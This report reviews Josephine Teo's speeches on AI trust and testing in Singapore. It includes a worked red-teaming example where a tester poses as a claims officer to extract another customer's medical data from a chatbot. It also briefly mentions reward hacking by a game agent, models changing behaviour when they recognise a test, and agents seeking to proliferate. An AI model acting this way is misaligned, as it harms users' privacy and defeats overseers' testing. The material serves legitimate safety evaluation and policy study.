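# Josephine Teo's speeches on trustworthy AI, 2022 to 2026

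## The 2022 and 2023 speeches on trust as the condition for adoption

Josephine Teo, a member of the governing People's Action Party, is Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information. She has held the post since May 2021 (Parliament of Singapore, *Mrs Josephine Teo*) and was previously Minister for Manpower. Her ministry was called the Ministry of Communications and Information until July 2024. It is responsible for cybersecurity and for regulating digital infrastructure, data protection and online content (MLex, *Singapore's communications ministry to become digital development ministry to reflect broader scope*, 2024). One of its agencies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), writes Singapore's guidance on AI.

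IMDA also works with the events company Informa Tech to run Asia Tech x Singapore (ATx), a yearly technology forum that began in 2021. ATx combines a trade exhibition with an invitation-only summit, and Teo gave her 2022 and 2023 speeches at the summit's AI conference, ATxAI. *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA* (Chia, 2023) reported that several hundred technology professionals heard the 2023 speech. In 2025, Teo chaired a closed-door meeting at ATx of ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations.

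A minister's speech at such a forum is not legally binding. Teo uses it to announce money, tools and guidance, and to tell companies what the government expects. A voluntary framework, such as the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore first issued in 2019, sets out recommended practice in more detail, but companies can ignore it without breaking any rule. A law creates duties that the state can enforce. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2025*, Teo (2025) cited a law against malicious AI-generated deepfakes in elections. Her announcements in 2022 and 2023 consisted of guidance, software and research money.

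### June 2022: from opaque models to lost participation

Teo first made the case for trust two months into the job. "A deficit of trust will eventually impede growth," Teo (2021) said in *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, adding that, more importantly, trust was a value worth upholding in itself. The following year she kept the economic argument and set out its steps.

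In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2022) argued that many AI applications remain a black box "even to knowledgeable engineers and scientists". Their builders can see the inputs and outputs but cannot explain how one led to the other. If the training data do not represent the population, the model may treat some groups worse than others, even if nobody intended it. Uncorrected bias erodes trust in the technology, and people and businesses then participate less, which threatens the digital economy as a whole. She acknowledged that AI decisions are generally faster than human ones and sometimes more accurate, so she argued that governance should help people use AI safely rather than hold them back from using it.

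The last step in the argument, from lost trust to "reduced participation", comes from a different part of the speech, where Teo was discussing cybersecurity. On biased AI, she said only that "one can imagine" trust eroding over time, and she cited no survey and no case of a service that users had abandoned. Unlike most hacking victims, people denied a loan by a biased model usually do not find out that they were harmed. Opacity, the first step in the argument, hides the bias from the people whose trust is supposed to fall, so the argument also requires someone to find the bias and make it known.

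### What AI Verify could and could not show

AI Verify, which Teo presented in the same speech, is a framework and software toolkit for what she called "voluntary self-assessment by AI system owners". A company declares how its system should perform, runs the tests, and can then show the results to customers, business partners or regulators.

The framework names eleven principles, including fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. Three of them (security, data governance, and inclusive growth and well-being) had no assessment method in the 2022 pilot, according to *AI Verify*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank. For the other eight, the company completes process checks, which require documents such as a risk assessment or a policy on who oversees the system. Only fairness, explainability and robustness also have technical tests, for which the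 toolkit bundles existing open-source software.

If a bank tests a model that decides on loans, the explainability software estimates how much each input, such as income, contributed to a decision. The robustness test checks whether the model still performs well on unexpected input. To test fairness, the bank chooses a metric and the attributes it considers sensitive, such as sex and age. The toolkit then compares the model's output with the correct answers on record to check whether those attributes skew the output. Everything runs on the bank's own systems, so the data and the model stay there, and the toolkit produces a report.

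The bank controls most of what that report can reveal. It chose which attributes to test, so a model that treats an ethnic minority badly can still produce a clean report if the bank left ethnicity off the list. The bank also set the benchmark, because the pilot version had no thresholds, and a company can choose one that is easy to meet. The process checks record whether a document exists, not whether anyone follows it. The government was open about much of this. According to MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022), AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias.

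The pilot also had no outside check. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, listed independent testers and certification bodies among the things a working system would still need. Teo did not announce an accreditation programme for such testers until May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Even so, a company that declares a fairness figure gives others a claim to hold it to, and Teo hoped that companies would develop shared benchmarks for acceptable results as more of them used the toolkit.

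Teo has given two different accounts of where AI Verify was launched. In her ATxAI speech in June 2022, she said that she had launched it "last week at Davos", the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. In her 2025 keynote, she said that it "was launched at ATx in 2022". The Davos account is right, because MDDI dated its release on the announcement there 26 May, six days before the ATxAI speech. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* reports that Teo announced a wider international pilot of the tool at ATx, which may explain the mix-up.

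Existing test methods had limits, and Teo also used the 2022 speech to launch the Digital Trust Centre, a research body at Nanyang Technological University. Its S$50 million came from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022). Teo had promised the sum a year earlier, to be spent over five years. The centre was to train 100 researchers and work on ways of sharing and computing on data without exposing them, on digital identity, and on algorithms that evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. Only part of this work relates to the black-box problem, so the S$50 million is better understood as funding for digital trust in general than for AI safety.

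### June 2023: electricity, the public good and a new set of risks

By the next ATxAI conference, OpenAI had released ChatGPT. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2023) compared AI with electricity for audiences outside the industry. Electricity does little by itself and becomes useful through appliances. AI likewise supplies a general power, "human-like intelligence" at far lower cost, which suits a country that depends on its people's skills. Misused appliances can electrocute people, and "inappropriate use of AI can also do great harm", so she argued that users need guardrails and products need to be safe by design.

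The comparison with electricity explains well why one technology is used in so many trades, but it explains the hazards less well because it attributes them to improper use. A person can use a chatbot as its maker intended and still get a false answer stated with confidence. Electrical safety standards are also based on settled physics, whereas Teo conceded in the same speech that effective safeguards for AI "will take time and good research to discover".

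Her slogan for the speech was "AI for the Public Good", which she was still using in 2026. It meant that the government should lead in trying out and using AI, that workers should learn AI skills on the job as well as in courses, and that the state should shield society from the most serious risks. Her examples came mostly from public services. Software had sorted residents' reports of broken swings and lampposts since 2015. Other systems looked for anomalies in scanned images of cargo, and a phishing detector checked 120,000 websites a day. The 2022 argument concerned people who might stay away from AI. In these examples, citizens do not decide whether to adopt AI because the state uses it on their behalf, so trust comes closer to meaning consent.

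On the risks themselves Teo was brief. What was new in her own words was the weight on misuse: in 2022 the danger had been a model that its data had biased, and now it was also a person who turns a powerful tool to bad ends. For the particulars she pointed to a discussion paper that IMDA and Aicadium, an AI company backed by the state investor Temasek, released that day. AI Verify Foundation's *Generative AI* sets out six risks:

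- mistakes and "hallucinations", meaning false answers that look convincing;
- loss of privacy, because a model can memorise records from its training data and repeat them;
- disinformation, toxic content and cyber-attacks on a larger scale;
- copyright disputes;
- bias that passes from a general model into every product built on it;
- the difficulty of giving an AI system the right goal.

As an example of the last risk, the paper describes a game-playing agent that repeatedly crashed itself because crashing earned points. A year later, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) divided the six risks into older ones that generative AI had reinforced (bias, misuse and lack of explainability) and new ones (hallucination, copyright infringement and value alignment).

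Hallucination changes the trust argument more than the other risks do, because a chatbot's errors appear in front of its users, while bias in a loan model stays hidden. The discussion paper's cases included a sexual harassment scandal that ChatGPT had made up about a law professor, as Chia reported. The 2022 argument lacked somebody to discover the fault, but millions of users now see such errors first-hand. If distrust drives people away, the effect should show in their use of generative AI.

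Teo announced that Singapore would make its AI Verify toolkit open source, so that anyone could use, inspect and extend it. The toolkit could not yet test models that write free text. It ran technical tests only on models that sort items into classes or predict a number, and mostly on tables and images, according to Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). The government gave the job of extending it to a new not-for-profit body, the AI Verify Foundation, and a toolkit for generative AI, Project Moonshot, followed in 2024.

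Seven "premier" members set the Foundation's direction: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. More than 50 others, including Meta, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines, joined as general members. These companies know how the systems work, and a test they helped write is more likely to be used. But they also sell or run the systems being tested, and companies hold six of the seven premier seats. Open code partly offsets this because outsiders can check how a test works, but it does not give them access to a company's model or its results.

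### Do people stop using what they distrust?

Teo has since made the claim more strongly. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week*, Teo (2024) said that without a foundation of trust, support for AI could diminish and "even grow into pushback that would one day result in a standstill". Two years later, she spoke in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. In *Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo’s Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, Teo (2026) said governments need to build trust "because people will not use a technology they do not ...".

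Teo's predictions of what would happen without trust differ. In 2022 she expected a gradual withdrawal, and in 2024 she expected the public to turn against AI and block it politically. The Geneva sentence makes trust a precondition of any use, and American survey figures fit it badly. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 49 per cent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Pew changed the question in between, so the size of the rise is approximate. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected it to be good. Seventy-one per cent thought it would make their personal information less secure.

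The gap is wider still in a Quinnipiac University poll reported in The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In that poll, 51 per cent used AI for research, up from 37 per cent, and 21 per cent trusted the results. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily personal use rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025. Over roughly the same time, the share of Americans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 per cent, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Young adults, who stand out for their use of AI, are the most pessimistic about it.

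Survey data on people who don't use chatbots gives some support to Teo's view that adoption depends on trust. Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 45 per cent of American adults who do not use them gave distrust of their accuracy as a major reason, and 54 per cent gave worry about their personal information. Since about half of US adults are non-users, distrust of accuracy is a major reason for a little under a quarter of all US adults. But the most common major reason was lack of interest, at 60 per cent, which better safeguards would do little to change.

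Comparisons between countries also give some support to Teo's view that adoption depends on trust. In a 47-country study, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found that 80 per cent of people in emerging economies used AI regularly and 57 per cent trusted it, compared with 58 and 39 per cent in advanced economies. Use and trust were both higher in emerging economies, but using AI may lead people to trust it as easily as trust leads them to use it, and the study links knowledge of AI to both. In both groups, more people used AI than trusted it.

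The Geneva sentence holds up better as a weaker claim, that trust affects what people use AI for, and probably how carefully they check it, more than whether they use it. A defender of the original sentence could reply that these surveys measure a higher level of trust than use requires, since someone who tells a pollster that AI is untrustworthy may still trust it enough to look up a recipe. That is surely true of many users, and it fits the Pew figures, in which 42 per cent of adults search for information with chatbots and 20 per cent seek medical advice from them. But if every use counts as proof of enough trust, the sentence is true by definition and no survey could be evidence against it.

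Hospitals, banks and public services are different. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer or see a doctor, but a patient has no such choice when a hospital uses a model to read a scan, and may not know that it does. An error harms the patient and the hospital has to answer for it, so a careful hospital will want evidence before it relies on the system. Teo's 2021 speech already mentioned medical diagnosis and credit scoring. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, Teo (2026) said that the stakes were rising as AI became embedded in healthcare, finance, transport and public services.

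Public opinion is also less forgiving here. Gallup found that Americans still rate AI below people at giving medical and financial advice, although the gap has narrowed. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80 per cent said they would refuse a job with an AI supervisor. Gillespie and colleagues found that, across 47 countries, 70 per cent thought AI regulation necessary and 43 per cent thought existing laws sufficient. These findings do not amount to a standstill, and what people tell pollsters they would refuse is a poor guide to what they actually refuse. Singapore may also be further from a standstill than the United States, since the 47-country study places it among the advanced economies with comparatively high trust and use. Still, the 2024 version of Teo's argument fits institutions better than the other two, because people who cannot opt out of a public service can complain, sue or vote.

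It also means that falling use cannot serve as a warning that something is wrong. A benefits office can keep running a system that claimants distrust, and they will still apply because they need the money. Whether they trust the system is then weak evidence of whether they should. In her 2026 keynote, Teo said that what Singapore uses "must be worthy of trust", which fits this case better than the phrase she used in Geneva.

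## The 2024 keynote on testing tools and the absence of a general AI law

On 31 May 2024, Teo told the ATxAI conference how Singapore meant to make AI trustworthy without a law written for AI. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo at Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence* (Teo, 2024) describes three sets of tools: laws and regulations, research into risks and how to reduce them, and practical guidance backed by testing software. She adopted the standard set by Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, who had told the forum that week that AI regulation should aim for what is possible and attainable, and for "the next best".

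The research was at an early stage. In December 2023 Singapore had gathered leading AI researchers, who drew up 12 questions for the field, many on reliability, fairness and safety. A new centre for online safety had prototypes that could detect toxic language, deepfake videos and scam messages. The Digital Trust Centre, which Teo had launched in 2022, had become Singapore's AI Safety Institute. She cited no finding from this work that had changed a rule, so in 2024 Singapore had to rely mostly on the other two sets of tools to govern AI.

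### Harms that existing law already covers

Teo said Singapore had no overarching AI law and "no immediate plans" for one, partly because existing law already covers many of the harms. If false news spreads online and debunking it is in the public interest, the government can issue a correction notice, whether the news was written by a person or a model. Employers are likewise accountable for biased hiring whether or not they use AI.

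The hiring example is weaker than the one about false news because Singapore had guidelines on fair employment at the time but did not yet have its workplace fairness legislation. Teo also said that many employers did not yet intend to use AI for recruitment, mostly because they worried about biased outcomes. She gave no figures, but this is a better example of distrust slowing adoption than anything in her 2022 speech, because employers can choose whether to use the technology and must answer for the results if they do.

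Her other reason was that amending a law is sometimes more efficient than writing a new one. For example, Singapore added an offence to its Penal Code for sextortion, which is threatening to distribute intimate images of a victim. It made sure the offence covers deepfakes, since a fake image can cause the same distress as a real one.

Both reasons depend on the view that the law should deal with the harm and the person who caused it, whatever technology they used. This approach suits sextortion, where the victim knows about the threat and the person making it is plainly at fault. It suits biased hiring less well, because a rejected applicant, like someone refused a loan, rarely learns of the bias, and the fault may lie with the employer, the firm that built the hiring software or the developer of the underlying model.

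Singapore's government had announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI the day before the keynote. In it, the AI Verify Foundation wrote that the allocation of responsibility "may not be immediately clear" and that it would be useful to consider making legal frameworks more flexible. It cited European Union proposals to make it simpler for users to prove that an AI product had harmed them.

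Teo herself made a broader concession, saying that dealing with the harmful effects of AI is one thing, but it is "quite another to prevent them from happening in the first place". Correction notices, fair-employment rules and the sextortion offence all apply after somebody has done something wrong, and none of them requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

### Seatbelts in 2023, the first cars in 2024

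In her 2024 keynote, Teo used road safety to explain what prevention would involve. She had also used it in 2023 to make her usual argument about trust and adoption, saying that brakes, speed limits, seatbelts and airbags "can promote confidence among road users" and that safety mechanisms would do the same for AI.

In 2024 Teo set her car analogy in the period when cars were first sold to the masses. "We didn't understand all the risks," she said, or know all the measures that could reduce them. Her 2023 version explained why known safeguards were worth having, but in this one the safeguards are still unknown, so the government should find out what works before it legislates. Persisting with research would give Singapore "a much stronger basis for new laws and regulations", grounded in evidence. She was therefore arguing for a later law, and in the same speech called regulation "necessary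 and insufficient".

Singapore's experience supports waiting to legislate. If Parliament had written the 2022 AI Verify tests into law, companies would have had to run checks that did not work on chatbots, which became the main new concern a year later.

But cars also killed people while lawmakers were learning, including pedestrians who had never bought one. Those deaths left evidence because crashes are hard to miss and police and hospitals keep records. An unfair rejection by a hiring model leaves no such trace, so waiting produces evidence about AI only if somebody collects it.

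The 2024 framework makes recommendations under nine dimensions. Companies should settle in advance who is responsible for what, according to how much control each has over the system. Developers should publish something like a food label that lists the types of training data, the test results, the known risks and the intended use. Companies should also report serious incidents, let outsiders test their systems, guard them against attack and help people tell where AI-generated content came from. Governments should support safety research, train workers and widen access to AI.

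All of this is voluntary. The AI Verify Foundation contrasted its advice on incidents with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. A government needs to know far less about which safeguards work to require reporting than to require the safeguards themselves, and the reports would supply the evidence that Teo wanted. Her car comparison is a good argument against prescribing safeguards too early, but not against compulsory reporting. The strongest objection to a reporting law is that it would need a definition of a severe incident, which the foundation treated as unsettled.

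### Taking a chatbot through Project Moonshot

Teo used the keynote to release Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing generative AI. AI Verify does the same for older models. Moonshot combines benchmarks, which score a system's replies to a fixed set of prompts, with red teaming, in which a tester plays an adversary and tries to make the system misbehave.

Suppose a travel insurer wants to check its customer chatbot. A developer first sets up a connector, the code through which Moonshot sends prompts to the chatbot and collects its replies. She then assembles a dataset of 100 customer questions, such as whether a policy covers a missed flight, each paired with the correct answer. In its documentation, the AI Verify Foundation calls the combination of a dataset, a template for wording the prompts and a metric a "recipe", and a set of one or more recipes a "cookbook".

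Moonshot puts the 100 questions to the chatbot. Since the replies are free text, another language model can judge whether each one agrees with the correct answer. If 93 do, the chatbot scores 93 per cent. The insurer has to decide whether that is good enough. IMDA's voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), reject a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

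The developer then opens a red-teaming session and asks for details of another customer's claim, but the chatbot refuses. She tries one of Moonshot's attack modules, which generate adversarial prompts automatically, and then poses as a claims officer, building on the chatbot's earlier replies. At the sixth message, the chatbot reveals the other customer's name and medical condition. The benchmark could not have found this fault because each of its questions was a separate exchange. The insurer adds a filter that removes personal data from replies and runs both tests again.

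Rare failures are harder to find. According to IMDA, detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk, but that figure is too low. If each prompt independently has a chance p of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.0001 and n = 10,000, this is about 63 per cent. Reaching 99.99 per cent takes about 92,000 prompts. A company that ran only 10,000 prompts would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the fault.

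In the 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation wrote that benchmarking and red teaming "still fall far short" of a robust assessment of a model's performance and safety. In the keynote, Teo called AI Verify "by no means a perfect tool", but she also said that XOPA.ai, a Singapore start-up that sells hiring software, used it to ensure that its systems were "free from bias". Her ministry had said in 2022 that the toolkit could not guarantee that a system was free from bias.

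IMDA has since begun adding the tests recommended in its Starter Kit to the Moonshot toolkit in stages, although in January 2026 its benchmarks for Singapore's law, general facts and locally harmful content were still in development. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. The standard builds on the Starter Kit and AI Verify, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

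### The common benchmark with MLCommons

Companies that write their own tests cannot easily compare results, so Teo also announced that the AI Verify Foundation would develop a common benchmark with MLCommons, a non-profit that runs widely used AI benchmarks. It would test the basic safety of language models "regardless of the context or use cases". She called the partnership a significant step towards harmonising such tests worldwide. MLCommons and the foundation said in their joint announcement that they were aiming for a "globally accepted baseline approach".

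The partners released version 1.0 of the benchmark, called AILuminate, in December 2024 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark*, 2024). *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it tests a chatbot with prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and hate. Specialised language models then identify replies that break the rules. Each language has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 hidden ones for the official test, so that developers cannot simply train their models on the questions.

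MLCommons sets most of the grades by comparing a system's rule-breaking replies with those of a reference system. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many. If the reference system broke the rules 120 times, two systems could both be "Good" even if one had 60 violations and the other had 180. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed standard of fewer than 0.1 per cent rule-breaking replies. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span more than one grade.

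The benchmark is less global than Teo hoped. Its developers say its prompts and marking rules follow American cultural norms, and in its Starter Kit, IMDA recommends the benchmark for content that is harmful or illegal "in Western context". IMDA is building separate benchmarks for Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia. MLCommons and the foundation released a trial version in Chinese at the 2025 summit, but MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* still presents the Chinese test as a demonstration with anonymised scores. Some local variation is sensible because countries differ on what counts as hateful or illegal, but it means that a single benchmark cannot settle what is safe "regardless of the context".

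The field has not settled on one test either. In December 2026 the model-testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public evaluations with its own adversarial test (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models. Much of the testing is therefore duplicated, which is a good argument for a common benchmark, even though the first attempt at one has not replaced the others.

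AILuminate's first version tests single exchanges with an ordinary user, but a skilled attacker can elicit unsafe responses much more often. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the testing company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of automatic improvement. MLCommons has since drafted a separate test for such attacks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models scored "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions, but nearly all did worse under attack, some by a full grade or more. These results support Moonshot's pairing of benchmarks with red teaming.

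### What the wait has produced, and who carried the risk

Singapore has no general AI law, but it has learned a good deal about testing AI. In 2025 the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot that paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations using generative AI across ten industries (Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*). The lessons went into IMDA's Starter Kit, which in turn went into the proposed international standard. In this case, Teo's choice to gather evidence before making rules produced useful results within two years.

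Evidence about the models themselves has been harder to get, because developers can withhold it. MLCommons left systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA out of its French results because their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked for the results to be omitted. Stanford HAI reports that leading developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stricter scoring may explain part of the drop, but the drop gives little reason to think that openness improves if governments wait. Companies that had signed commitments under the EU's AI Act tended to score higher, although more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

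Singapore could not have forced those developers to disclose much on its own, since most of them are based elsewhere. But it could have required reports from the banks, employers and hospitals that use AI in the country. It began moving towards binding rules only in 2026.

In the meantime, much of the risk fell on the people AI systems affect. Some developers had promised to cover copyright claims arising from the use of their products, which helps a business that publishes a model's output but not a patient or job applicant harmed by a model's error. In the 2024 framework, the AI Verify Foundation accepted that some cases would "fall through the cracks" and raised the idea of no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who is to blame, but left it for further study. Without such a scheme, an applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring model has to discover the error and work out which company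 caused it before she can claim compensation.

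## The 2025 and 2026 speeches on safety research shared between countries

In 2024 Teo planned to research first and legislate later, but Singapore could not do all the research alone. In 2025 and 2026 she argued that countries should share the research. She did so mostly at the International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety, a meeting of researchers that Singapore hosted shortly before the ATxSummit in both years.

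### Two audiences

The first exchange took place on 26 April 2025, a week before Singapore's general election. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025) told the researchers that voters choose their government but have little say over who shapes AI. She described systems that could plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks. Running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost over 99 per cent less than in late 2022, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were catching up with closed ones. Cheaper access helps both small businesses and scammers. She also raised "unsettling questions on AI alignment with human values", meaning whether AI systems will pursue what people want. She said Singapore already held aviation, healthcare and finance to high standards, but the science of AI safety was "still in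 its early stages".

A month later, her ATxSummit keynote was mostly about adoption. Teo launched a new version of a speech model for Southeast Asian languages, reported that 50,000 public officers used the government's in-house chatbot every month, and praised companies that had set up AI centres. About a quarter of the speech dealt with governance. She ended by saying that countries were not racing each other but racing "abusers of AI" and "powerful incentives to take excessive risks with AI". She did not say whose incentives she meant or what would weaken them.

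The two speeches of 2026 differed more in content, though they were only two days apart. On 18 May Teo gave the researchers her fullest account of the risks of advanced AI. On 20 May she told the ATxSummit about the National AI Missions, a programme to transform connectivity, advanced manufacturing, healthcare and finance. She also talked about a new airport terminal, delivery of services by robots and a research lab that NVIDIA was opening. She gave one sentence to the risks from autonomous agents, cyber threats and the erosion of trust in information. She did not mention job losses or loss of control, both of which she had raised on 18 May.

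Some of this change comes from the venue. Until 2024, Teo spoke at the forum's AI conference, where her last keynote was largely about governance. Since 2025, she has opened the main summit, where she is trying to attract investors. Still, she now says less about AI's risks to the businesses deciding whether to deploy it than to the scientists, who already know most of them.

### What she told the researchers in May 2026

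In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) named four concerns, including trust in information. AI scams are now so common that she called them "not even novel to talk about", and she worried more that people who cannot tell what is real online will stop trusting institutions and each other. Another concern was cybersecurity, and she mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that had already prompted questions in Parliament. She also expected AI to change work quickly, which makes professionals and mid-career workers anxious.

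Her last concern was over-dependence. A few companies and countries hold most of the world's advanced AI, so when a system fails, a government that relies on it may not know how it works or who decided on access to it.

Teo discussed loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, in two sentences under cybersecurity. She said studies suggested "adversarial behaviour by AI Agents" that try to proliferate at the expense of everything else, but did not name the studies.

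Teo spent much of the speech explaining why Singapore should care about safety. The country cannot outspend the biggest AI powers, so it offers companies "an environment of trust", and she called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She said that a company choosing where to build a research centre "should consider" whether the local AI ecosystem is stable, trusted and well governed, but she gave no example of a company that had followed this advice. She did name NVIDIA in the ATxSummit keynote, but she credited its new lab to Singapore's global connections as well as the country's record of trusted adoption, so the lab is weak evidence of how much safety counted.

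The claim is more convincing for a bank or hospital that wants to use AI than for a developer choosing a site. A country that wants to attract developers also has a reason to be lenient with them. Teo could point to aviation and finance, where Singapore has high standards and plenty of business, but both industries operate under binding rules.

She then asked companies that build the most powerful systems to recognise that these are no longer ordinary consumer products, and to explain what their systems can do, where they fall short and what safeguards they have. She asked researchers to work on making AI easier to test, monitor and control as well as more capable. She asked the whole field to include smaller countries in its work and to use Singapore as a partner for testing AI in real conditions. She attached no penalties to these requests. She also welcomed offers to fund the research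 projects that the meeting would prioritise.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2025 exchange produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research problems that AI safety scientists think most need work. According to the paper, eight experts, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote a draft. They based it on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 33 governments, and on existing lists of priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented, and the organisers revised the draft several times. The contributors spoke for themselves, so the agreement is between researchers and does not commit any government or company.

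It had three areas:

- risk assessment, which measures how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, which covers specifying how a system should behave, building it and checking that it behaves that way;
- control, which means monitoring a system after release and intervening when it goes wrong.

If a chatbot might help someone make a biological weapon, researchers working on risk assessment would measure how much it actually helps a novice. Those working on development would look for ways to keep dangerous material out of its training data, and those working on control would build monitors to catch suspicious requests once people are using it.

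Rivals can agree on such a list because some safety work, such as research on risk thresholds, gives a competitor little advantage. Song and colleagues call these "areas of mutual interest" and compare them to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. On the afternoon of her 2025 keynote, Teo took the list to a closed-door meeting of ministers and officials that she chaired at ATx. According to her *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025), the participants acknowledged the list as an important document for future discussions and talked about next steps such as incident reporting. They announced no joint budget or project.

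*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which are not listed as employers of the 2025 contributors. The main change was a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a small part of control. It was added because misuse and malfunctions had increased over the year. It covers preparing for failures that are not prevented, for example by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report covers managing the risks of AI agents.

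The update treats loss of control much more seriously than Teo's two sentences did. Some models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, could not get reliable evidence of a Claude 4.6 model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, and people may struggle to check the overseer. Both problems matter to Singapore because its approach depends on tests that measure how a system will behave in use.

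Bengio and colleagues also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods are not enough without "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". They describe the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images as comparatively mature, but say that adoption and common standards lag. This weakens the case Teo made in 2024 for doing the research before writing the law. Her argument still applies to loss of control, where nobody yet knows which safeguards work, but for some harms the research is already advanced enough to support legislation.

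### Joint tests in ten languages

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Teo announced a report on a test that several governments had run together. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* reported that she was "most encouraged" by the network of AI safety institutes behind the test because its members were taking joint action instead of just exchanging notes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

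The testers wanted to know whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Kiswahili or Korean. They translated up to 699 English prompts into each of nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore tested the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another language model then judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgments.

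Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's replies acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly lower than English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

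The automatic judge was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. Usually the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked about running a DNA test on it. The model mentioned legal issues but also explained what the test required, and the judge passed the reply while the human reviewer failed it. Project Moonshot lets companies use a language model as the judge, so a company testing a Japanese chatbot that way would need people to check the results.

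The figures are indicative, as Vij and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only two models, ran the tests once in each language and had few reviewers. Translation also caused problems that more reviewers would not fix. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid.

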